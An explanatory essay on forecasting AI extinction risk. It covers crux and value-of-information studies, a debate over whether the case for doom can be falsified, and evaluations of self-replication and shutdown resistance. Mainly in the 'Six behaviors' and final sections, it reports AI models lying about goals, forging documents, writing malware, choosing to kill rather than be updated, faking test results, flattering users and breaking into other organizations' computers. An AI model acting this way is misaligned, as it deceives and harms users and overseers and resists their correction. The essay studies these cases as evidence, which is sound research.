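The team then turned the ideas into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. "Major progress in interpretability by 2030", for instance, needs a rule for what counts as major. Eight superforecasters, all skeptical of the risk (their average estimate of extinction was about 0.25%), spent about a minute on each question. The team kept a small selection and asked the same eight people to spend about 20 minutes on each. They also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The five highest scores from each source were:

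| From the interviews | Mean POM VOI | From forecasting websites | Mean POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% | OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking or travel (by 2030) | 3.55% | A computer passes the Turing test in a bet between Kurzweil and Kapor | 0.27% |
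| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| A developer has to disable an AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions compared were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

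The ninefold figure probably overstates how much more informative the interview questions are than the popular ones. The websites' users had picked the popular questions because they found them interesting, and weren't trying to learn about extinction. The team had also screened the interview questions partly by how informative the eight raters found them, and then asked the same eight people to rate them again. As a check, the team included two questions drawn at random from those that had done badly in the screening, and the superforecasters rated both low again. So some of the advantage comes from the screening, which anyone could also apply to the popular questions.

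With eight raters, one person can also strongly affect a question's score. The question about people losing the vote or access to their money ranked first among the questions for 2030 with both the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 concerned experts, and an outlier raised its score in both groups. Every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings. They also note that all the superforecasters were skeptical and all the experts concerned, so it is unclear whether a difference between the groups comes from expertise or from the level of worry.

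One failure in the study is stronger evidence for measuring cruxes than the ninefold figure is. To save the experts' time, the team asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to screen questions on their behalf. The colleagues' choices were a weak guide to what the experts found informative. The colleagues ranked a question about companies letting AI make their purchases in the bottom half, but it came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

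### Eight weeks of looking for a shared crux

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together under neutral supervision and try to agree in advance on which evidence would change each side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one with the concerned and skeptical groups from April to May 2023. The 11 members of the skeptical group, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in a 2022 tournament. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

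The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and tried to produce cruxes, usually with a moderator. The participants also argued on a private forum, and most of the skeptics questioned outside specialists on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of the best into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and more carefully developed four for forecasts that took about an hour.

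By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one gave no reason, and one shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe.

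Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides had not talked past each other. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. Concerned participants could explain that killing every human is hard and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. Skeptics could explain that developers have incentives to be careless and that alignment is technically difficult. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without fully understanding it.

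It is also unclear whether adversarial collaborations usually produce agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and about 41% that it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas the participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments to go on, about an event up to 77 years away.

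### What each group would watch for

The researchers asked each participant how likely an event was and what their estimate would be if it happened. They calculated the estimate for the case where it didn't happen, using the averaging rule from Yudkowsky's essay. These are the median answers for seven of the events, all with a deadline of 2030:

| Event | Concerned: chance | If it happens | If not | Skeptical: chance | If it happens | If not |
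|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
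| Technologies that could kill everyone come within reach | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The government requires testing before AI models are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they won't always follow the averaging rule. But the rows show that the two groups were watching for different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and the people who work on it, but they also included a war between major powers, which would have doubled the group's median estimate. Skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and about demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. The concerned group already expected fairly quick progress in lethal technologies, and its median member would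 not have changed their estimate at all if that progress occurred.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but a demonstration would have raised their median estimate tenfold. If no evaluator found such a model by 2030, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities they feared. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

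The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggests that nobody should expect much more, because if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because two people can agree about what an event would mean and disagree about whether it will happen, as the case of Alice and Bob shows. The groups in the study differed a good deal over what would happen by 2030, but those differences had little to do with their disagreement about 2100. They were 70 points apart on mandatory testing, for example, but the median member of each group didn't think it mattered to the risk.

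Individuals had better cruxes than their groups. For the typical concerned participant, the best question had a POM VOI of 5.29%, and for the typical skeptic it was 9.53%. Yet no question with a 2030 deadline scored above 2.43% for the median member of the concerned group, or above 1.15% for the median skeptic. People on the same side would apparently be moved by different events, which is a reason to write a personal list of observations instead of borrowing one. The individual figures are probably too high, though. Most of these forecasts took about ten minutes, and when someone gives more than 30 hurried answers, the one that looks most informative is likely to look that way partly because of an error.

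### Why growth and new abilities ranked low

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included faster economic growth, mandatory testing, AI risk becoming a partisan issue, and AI systems writing published review articles and popular apps on their own. Questions about several milestones in AI ability had little more value. Both groups thought AI would more likely than not reach the study's coding milestone by 2030 (65% for the concerned group and 70% for the skeptics), but that question had no value for the median skeptic and very little for the median concerned participant.

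This surprises people who follow AI news, most of which is about new abilities. It is probably because both groups already expected AI to become very powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They could learn something about the pace from a milestone in 2028, but they disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond. Someone whose p(doom) is low because they doubt such AI will ever exist should treat the same milestone very differently.

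Economic growth ranked low on some versions of the question, but not all. The concerned group's most informative question, with a median POM VOI of 8.93%, was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. Such growth wouldn't necessarily raise a participant's estimate. One participant, under the alias Xander, said he would lower his to perhaps 25% if humanity got through such a year, because superhuman AI would then almost certainly have existed for a while without killing everyone. In the interview study, the superforecasters rated the growth of deep learning revenue above every popular question from the websites, although these eight people had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

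Someone making a conditional forecast can estimate how an event would change the risk if nothing else changed, or what they would believe on learning that the event had happened. Xander was doing the second, and he didn't think that growth protects people. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants answered the same way, so a high estimate after some event doesn't mean that the person thinks the event is harmful. This is the right reading for a tripwire, because people who see the event in 2030 will also learn about everything that came with it.

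The researchers relay a suggestion that people fill in the details of an event according to what they already fear. If the event is "an AI resists being shut down", a concerned participant may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that meets the wording. Their conditional estimates would then differ because they were imagining different events, which could make the groups look further apart than they are. More detailed resolution criteria would reduce this problem.

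### Waiting for other people to change their minds

For each group, the most informative 2030 question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would have dropped to 6% if respected alignment researchers had revised their views, presumably towards less worry. The median skeptic's estimate would have moved to 1% if superforecasters had become more concerned. Questions about the other side's people were less informative for both groups.

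Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to have been thinking about information than about social pressure. If people whose judgment one trusts change their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened. A question about peers therefore covers surprises that nobody put on the list, which helps explain why it scores so well.

A change in other forecasters' estimates is a poor trigger for changing one's own. Someone who says "I'll worry when the superforecasters worry" has not said which event would justify worrying, and if the superforecasters are all waiting for one another, nobody changes their estimate. This trigger also offers little protection against post hoc rationalization, because peers tend to share the same hopes and read the same news. A person could use it as a fallback if they named the peers in advance and looked at why those peers had changed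 their estimates.

### Beyond 2030

The researchers estimate that any single near-term question could explain perhaps 5 to 10% of the disagreement. This is partly because, under Carlsmith's limit, someone whose estimate is 0.1%, like the median skeptic, can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The seven years to 2030 are also a small part of the time to 2100. The project may have missed the best questions, and the institute invited readers to find better ones.

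Several questions together might explain more than any one alone. If evaluators find a model that seeks power, AI will probably also be writing much of its own code, and people who would barely change their estimates after either event might change them a lot after both. The researchers didn't ask for forecasts on combinations in the adversarial collaboration, so they can't test this with its results. In the interview study, they did ask the eight superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of four events, but they found the task demanding and didn't ask the experts to do it.

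The groups' estimates were much closer over longer periods. The researchers asked about the next thousand years and widened the outcomes to include a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median probability of at least one of these outcomes was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would settle which approach works better.

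The strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap between the two groups, but not most of it. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the skeptical group's was 1%. One reader of the institute's summary, who otherwise agrees with the concerned group, finds its focus on extinction confusing because he thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. He also asks whether humans who defer to AI advisers that really serve their interests would count as displaced. A broader definition might have changed which events would move people's estimates most.

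These results suggest that listing observations for 2030 in advance can keep forecasters honest and move their estimates by a few points, but it shouldn't be expected to bring groups like these into agreement. Someone at 25% might expect the next few years to prove them right or wrong, but neither group found observations that would do that when it tried to name them.

### What later work adds

VOI depends on what people say they would think after an event, and nobody knows yet whether they will actually think it. McCaslin and colleagues list this among the things to check once the 2030 questions resolve. A participant who wrote 6% for a world in which alignment researchers have changed their minds may find reasons to settle at 18% if that happens. Until someone checks, a high POM VOI shows only that a person expects to learn from an event, not that they will.

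The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved towards nearer-term, narrower risks. In a forum thread titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive writes that superforecasters and experts have been relatively aligned on how AI affects biological and cyber risks. That fits the 2023 results, since people who disagree about 2100 may largely agree about what AI will soon help an attacker do.

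The institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. Its early results show that questions about peers need careful wording. On average, members estimated that 23% of their colleagues would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The first version of the report presented this figure as the probability of that scenario. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Forecasting what other people will say is different from forecasting what will happen, and this distinction also applies to the cruxes that did best in 2023.

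Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use such results to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views on long-term risk, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, its follow-up to the 2022 tournament. If one group's forecasts for 2030 prove much better, its estimate for 2100 will look more credible. The institute does not say how much more credible, but a reader who intends to side with the more accurate group could decide that now.

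## Whether the case for doom makes predictions that could fail

The concerned participants in the 2023 project could at least name events that would move their estimates a little. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the best-known case for doom doesn't allow even that. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The critics aren't neutral, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and their opponents say its work will destroy the world.

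### The charge

The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers train such a system with anything like today's methods, it will have goals that nobody chose and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, which favored ancestors who ate well and had children but produced people who love ice cream and use birth control, neither of which anyone watching early humans could have predicted.

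Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the systems that exist now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. They call a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals "functionally unfalsifiable" if it applies only to systems that nobody has built, because no experiment today can count against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment well before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, appeared. The critics also say that the two neither foresaw these models nor predicted that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly. When the models turned out mostly friendly, the two men answered that their theory had always been compatible with this. The critics suspect that the two either reinterpreted their old claims or had made them vague enough to fit anything, and think the result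 is the same either way. This is the serious part of the charge for anyone with a p(doom), because evidence can't change an estimate that can be made to fit any result afterwards.

The essay compares the book's method to theology. It would not make the same comparison for people who think the Earth is flat, because their mistaken belief started from something they saw.

The historical complaint is somewhat too sweeping. In a conversation in late 2021, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the abilities of GPT-3, an early language model, were evidence for a rival view of AI held by Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky answered that they were some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic. That is only one concession, and it concerned abilities, while the critics care most about friendliness. Yudkowsky has also made at least one testable prediction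 of doom, which failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The failure is a reason to distrust his dates, but it is weak evidence about whether training gives AI systems strange goals, and Shariatmadari warns that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

### Six behaviors, two readings

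Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems. Their book has a website that answers readers' questions, and one answer, If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six cases:

1. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write malware that spreads by itself.
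2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models from several companies showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
4. Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and talking like a Nazi.
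5. ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
6. Several chatbots fed users' delusions, and some of those users became psychotic or suicidal.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the list is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and quite unlike what one would expect if AI systems were easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues think the same six cases look human, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that such behavior is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemites. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 partly supports them. It found the extreme actions rare and hard to bring out in the released version, though more common than in earlier models.

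S.K., a pseudonymous forum author who answered the essay line by line, gives two examples of AI behavior that looks less human. GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. Grok called itself MechaHitler after xAI, according to the prompt S.K. quotes, had told it only that it shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Almost no ordinary employee would respond to that instruction by taking on such a persona. The spirals are a weaker example, because human writing is full of mystical talk about spirals, which the model could have picked up. S.K. also doubts that human drives in AI systems would be good news, because aligning such systems might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from becoming Nazis.

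The two sides are comparing the "alien drives" theory with different rivals. To use invented numbers, a list like this might have had a 90% chance of turning up by 2025 if the systems have alien drives, 90% if they have human ones, and 30% if it is easy to make them nice. The list would then be three times as likely if the systems have alien drives as if they are easy to make nice, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But the critics would be right that it doesn't favor alien drives over human ones, since it is equally likely under both. The 30% may also be too low. Millions of people talk to these systems every day, so journalists will have plenty to report even if only one conversation in a million goes badly wrong. Someone who takes "easy to make nice" to mean "nice nearly always" should therefore have expected a list like this too.

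### A prediction that would separate the readings

In this argument, "human" describes the systems' behavior and "alien" describes the reasons for it, so a better test has to examine those reasons. The ice cream example suggests one, because the odd side of human taste showed most clearly once people could make whatever they liked.

Researchers could give a model a huge range of things to produce or spend its time on, most of them unlike anything in its training, and let it search for those it chooses most consistently. They would then mix its 100 favorites with things people had chosen, and ask judges whether a person might want each one, without telling them which are which. If the model has human drives, its favorites should be familiar, such as grateful users, solved problems, or perhaps flattery and revenge. If its drives are alien, many of its favorites should be things nobody would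 want. Yudkowsky and Soares mention some hints of alien drives, including bad prose by GPT-5 that other models find delightful, and conversations between models that drift into gibberish.

Someone who thinks the two readings are equally likely might write down a prediction that judges will find no human explanation for at least half the favorites, and give this a 70% chance if the drives are alien and 20% if they are human. The overall chance is then 45%. If the prediction comes true, their estimate that the drives are alien rises from 50% to 78%, and if it fails, the estimate falls to 27%.

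Both sides would have objections to this test. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the strange behavior that jailbreaks (prompts designed to break a model's rules) produce, arguing that nobody will choose a superintelligence's inputs to make it fail. In this test, however, the model chooses the inputs, as a powerful system presumably would. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that a clever system would hide its real preferences, so a reassuring result would mean little. They could be right, but then an alarming result can't raise the estimate much either, unless it was unlikely to begin with. For example, if a reassuring result would lower the estimate only from 50% to 45%, and the chance of an alarming result is 45%, then an alarming result can raise the estimate only to 56%.

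### Why friendliness counts for little

Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behavior because of how language models are trained. Developers first train the models to imitate people, then repeatedly train them to sound friendly. A system that deeply wants to help would pass this training, but so would one with stranger drives that had learned to play the part, much as a model can role-play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. Both would act helpfully in ordinary conditions, so seeing a model act helpfully does little to show which kind it is.

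The critics think this reasoning would condemn anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many motives, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but suspecting poison is silly without specific evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody spent months adjusting the coworker's brain until they brought cookies. We also have long experience of coworkers, and almost none of them poison anyone.

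Their better argument is about how the systems behave. People give them new tools and put them into situations that never came up in training, yet Barnett and colleagues say we "rarely, if ever" catch one plotting to kill everyone. (They published this in November 2025, before the incidents described in the next section.) S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If that's right, the absence of plots is also about equally likely under either theory.

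This defense creates a difficulty for the six cases. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the same page that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because AI systems might modify themselves or a new method might produce systems unlike today's. If that makes today's models poor evidence, the spirals and the forged documents are poor evidence too. Misbehavior is still somewhat stronger evidence than good behavior, because developers train against misbehavior and for friendliness, which makes misbehavior more surprising. But if the alien theory made a list like theirs 90% likely, it made a clean record only 10% likely. On the invented numbers above, a clean record would have been seven times as probable if niceness were easy. Anyone who counts the list as evidence for doom therefore has to accept that a clean record in 2025 would have been strong evidence against it.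 Yudkowsky made the general point in the essay on conservation of expected evidence.

In this answer from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to naming a result that would lower their confidence. They recommend looking at edge cases to tell a deeply helpful system from a strange one, because the two would behave differently there. Good behavior in edge cases should therefore reassure them, but they don't say so, and they name no other result in the answer that would.

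### The first try

Even a long run of good results in edge cases might not reassure them much, because the book's central argument is that engineers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals. Once a system could succeed at either, it must never try, so the methods have to work the first time. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky writes that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

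Soares makes a related claim in *A central AI alignment problem*, using human evolution as an analogy. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which served reproduction very well. Later they became able to reason about reproduction and could have pursued it deliberately, but they invented condoms instead. Soares concludes that the good behavior people praise in a weak system will predictably fail to carry over once its abilities grow. This prediction could fail, since it rules out a system whose good behavior survives a great jump in ability. But the jump he cares most about comes last, so the most important test of the prediction would too.

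Barnett and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between before and after. They place Microsoft in between, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle region, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can watch them and correct faults. They compare this to people genetically engineering smarter humans over many generations. The last generation could defeat everyone else, but there would have been plenty of time to notice problems along the way.

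Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds that the book doesn't make clear why the break should be so clean. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus suggests they may be assuming a sudden leap past some threshold, like the one from chimpanzees to humans, which he thinks is far from certain. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith thinks the worry about alien drives has force, but he finds it less alarming for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make later ones safe.

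The break is a better crux than doom itself, because some evidence about it can arrive in time. The critics' view would gain support if developers spend several years catching systems that resist control in small ways, and the fixes keep working as the systems improve. The book's view would gain support if abilities leap within one generation and methods that worked on the previous model suddenly stop working. A reader could assign probabilities to both outcomes today. The transition Yudkowsky and Soares fear most would still come after these tests, so their estimate can reasonably move less than the critics would like, but it should move somewhat.

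### No alarm to wait for

Yudkowsky's best-known essay on evidence, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is about how people respond to warnings, though people sometimes read it as a claim that no warning will come. It describes a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke began to fill a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned reacted only 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when they were coughing. Yudkowsky thinks each student was afraid of looking foolish in front of the others. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and that its main use is to let everybody leave without embarrassment.

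He argues that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can). In the passage that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes, he concludes that people must either act without a signal or wait until it is too late to help much.

The essay is compatible with the case for doom making predictions, and if anything it supports tripwires. Yudkowsky imagines learning that aliens will land in thirty years and hearing somebody say it's too early to prepare. He thinks that in a saner world others would ask that person for a schedule of what to start and when, and that someone without a schedule is just procrastinating. One reader of the fire alarm essay suggested asking AI researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, and another added that they should be asked how much warning it would give. A private alarm avoids the problem in the experiment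 because the person who set it doesn't have to check how others are reacting first.

### Testable compared with what?

Online arguments about whether the case for doom is unfalsifiable have produced two accounts of what the word means. On the first, it makes sense only as a comparison between theories. For example, people who say that a fire will kill a dog in a burning room predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. That prediction can test their theory against the theory that the fire will go out, but not against the theory that the room will get hotter and the dog will somehow be fine. People who hold either of those last two views about the dog in the hotter room, that it will die or that it will be fine, expect the same things until the end, so if one theory is untestable, both are.

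Defenders of the doom case point to its history. Years ago, most people thought human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes, while MIRI said it was coming and would kill everyone. As evidence came in, many of the doubters conceded the first claim, then complained that the second was untestable, which the defenders understandably find annoying.

On the second account, a theory can also be testable by itself. Suppose one theory implies that the sky is green, another that it isn't, and a third that it could be either. The third is worth less because no observation could contradict it. A person who holds this view notes that many early predictions about AI used the word "can". MIRI's first blog post, in 2007, implied that an AI can make money or be charismatic. That has held up, but an uncharismatic chatbot in 2025 wouldn't have refuted it.

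To see what each account gets right, suppose that in 2005 someone gave each of four theories a 25% chance, and that by 2025 general-purpose AI had arrived and mostly behaved well in ordinary use.

| Theory | Chance that such AI arrives by 2025 | Chance that it mostly behaves well | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays limited | 5% | 90% | 2% |
| AI becomes powerful and stays safe | 90% | 95% | 44% |
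| AI becomes powerful and eventually kills everyone | 90% | 90% | 41% |
| Anything could happen | 50% | 50% | 13% |

(The last column is the product of the two chances in each row, divided by the total of those products for all four rows.) The deadly theory rises from 25% to 41%, and almost all of that gain comes from "AI stays limited" and "anything could happen". It gains nothing relative to the theory that powerful AI stays safe. So the first account is right that a theory can pass a hard test against one rival and face no test against another. But "anything could happen" has lost about half its probability without being contradicted, because it spread its probability over every outcome and so gave the one that occurred a lower chance than the theories that predicted it.

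The second account matters most if the deadly theory is vague about behavior. If its holder gives good behavior in ordinary use a 50% chance, because strange drives might or might not show, the deadly theory ends at 28% instead of 41%, and the safe one at 53%. Both versions of the deadly theory are compatible with friendly chatbots, but they end 13 points apart. Yudkowsky and Soares say that helpful AI is not in tension with their theory, but no probability from 2005 exists, so nobody can now find out whether they would have given it 90% or 50%.

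An untestable theory isn't necessarily false, either. People who had spent their whole lives in an underground bunker, without delicate instruments, couldn't confirm that all masses attract each other. "Things fall down" would explain everything they saw, yet Newton would still be right. But they wouldn't be justified in being 99.5% sure of his theory. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky gave the journalist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Critics reply that someone with such a confident model should be able to make sharp predictions about nearer events, just as an astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit can tell people where to point a telescope. A defender could answer that someone can be sure of losing to a chess program without predicting any of its moves. But that confidence comes from thousands of earlier games, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

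### Whether the numbers mean anything

Cosmos Institute takes a third position and rejects the exercise, objecting that a probability of extinction describes only the speaker's state of mind. Probabilities that inform us about the world usually come from a group of similar cases, such as past patients. For a unique event, somebody has to choose the group, and AI extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a species dying out, or something with no precedent. Each choice suggests a different number. An estimate can also rise from 5% to 7.5% because someone thought of a new route to disaster, with no observation to count against the change.

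Forecasters with good records don't solve the problem, in this view, because they earned those records on questions that resolved soon and resembled earlier ones. Early in the COVID pandemic, researchers could feed hospital figures into models and compare the results with actual deaths. No tested model links findings about deceptive AI systems to the chance of extinction, so a person who sets a tripwire such as "27% if an AI system escapes" is guessing at the connection.

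An example from Lohn, who shares much of the worry, suggests that the estimate can still be updated. Someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three. They might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, although the evidence guarantees only 1/6 and allows as much as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance.

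Suppose the person now looks at a fourth side. If it has a star, two of the four known sides do, and the natural estimate is 1/2. If it is blank, the estimate is 1/4. The person expected a star there with probability 1/3, and 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 is 1/3, so the update is consistent. Someone who had already seen all six sides and counted two stars would also say 1/3, but would learn nothing from looking again. So of Lohn's two experts who both say 25%, the one with almost no evidence has more reason to write down what would change the estimate. The example assumes that the hidden sides are something like the visible ones, and people dispute that assumption for AI.

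Tripwires also include a part that can be tested. Most people who estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 won't live to see whether it happens, but the 30% chance of a confirmed escape by 2028 can be scored, along with the same person's other near-term predictions. Cosmos Institute would presumably welcome that part, since it advises making falsifiable claims about things such as deceptive behavior and ability thresholds. Its objection still applies to the other part, the guessed link between the escape and catastrophe.

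The disagreement is smaller for policy than it sounds. Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. They fund several approaches, prefer cheap measures they can reverse, and wait for visible milestones before committing more. Lohn would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. He shows that the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023, which gave estimates of 25% and 0.1%, could in principle see equally little evidence for catastrophe, with both holding a Belief of 0.05%. They would then disagree about the strength of the evidence against it and about how much remains unknown.

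Lohn's method has its own weaknesses. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and each is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If each is instead certain that the rest means safety, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules one uses. Lohn concedes that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

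### What would refute "iteration will fix it"?

Barnett and colleagues argue that companies made cars and planes safe by releasing versions, finding faults and correcting them. They say the same process made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and they expect it to keep working. A skeptic can ask them what they asked Yudkowsky and Soares, which is what evidence would count against their theory, because any number of faults in the current version is compatible with the claim that the next one will fix them.

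Jailbreaks look like a good candidate for a refutation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nothing the companies have tried has prevented them, and that the best jailbreakers often succeed within hours of a model's release. The critics could set this aside, since they think tricky prompts show little about what an AI would do by itself. They can't set aside flattery and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, as the model that faked its tests did), because they call these the most plausible risks. If iteration works at all, it should work on these two problems.

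They could therefore write: "By 31 December 2029, outside testers will find that the leading companies' newest models cheat on programming tasks at least as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 2025." Someone 80% confident that iteration works might give this prediction a 15% chance if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Their confidence in iteration should then fall to 55% if the prediction comes true and rise to 87% if it doesn't. A lower rate could also mean that the models had become better at hiding their cheating, which is the doubt Ines raised about the 2028 report.

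The optimists' evidence from GPT-1 to GPT-5 tests whether companies can repair systems that can't stop them. Their argument also needs repairs to keep working on systems that can sometimes resist, which this evidence doesn't cover. They expect a middle region in which AI systems spend years being as hard to switch off as Microsoft. They should therefore be able to predict roughly when the first such system will appear, how soon its developers would notice that it was resisting, and how long a correction could take before the optimists would stop calling it iteration.

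## Misbehavior by AI systems as a test

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents at two leading companies had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools, with little supervision.) These events bear on the optimists' expectation that systems will start to resist control while developers can still catch and correct them. They also bear on what skeptics said in 2023 would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues found that real demonstrations of danger would move the skeptics much more than theory had. If an AI deliberately swung a democratic election without human direction, for example, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.5%.

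### The questions as written

For the crux that best suited both groups, forecasters had to say whether METR, "or a project with similar objectives", would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models have three abilities:

1. They can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", which means detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
2. They can "effectively acquire resources", physical or digital, that they need to run and to make copies.
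3. They can resist attempts to shut them down when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment.

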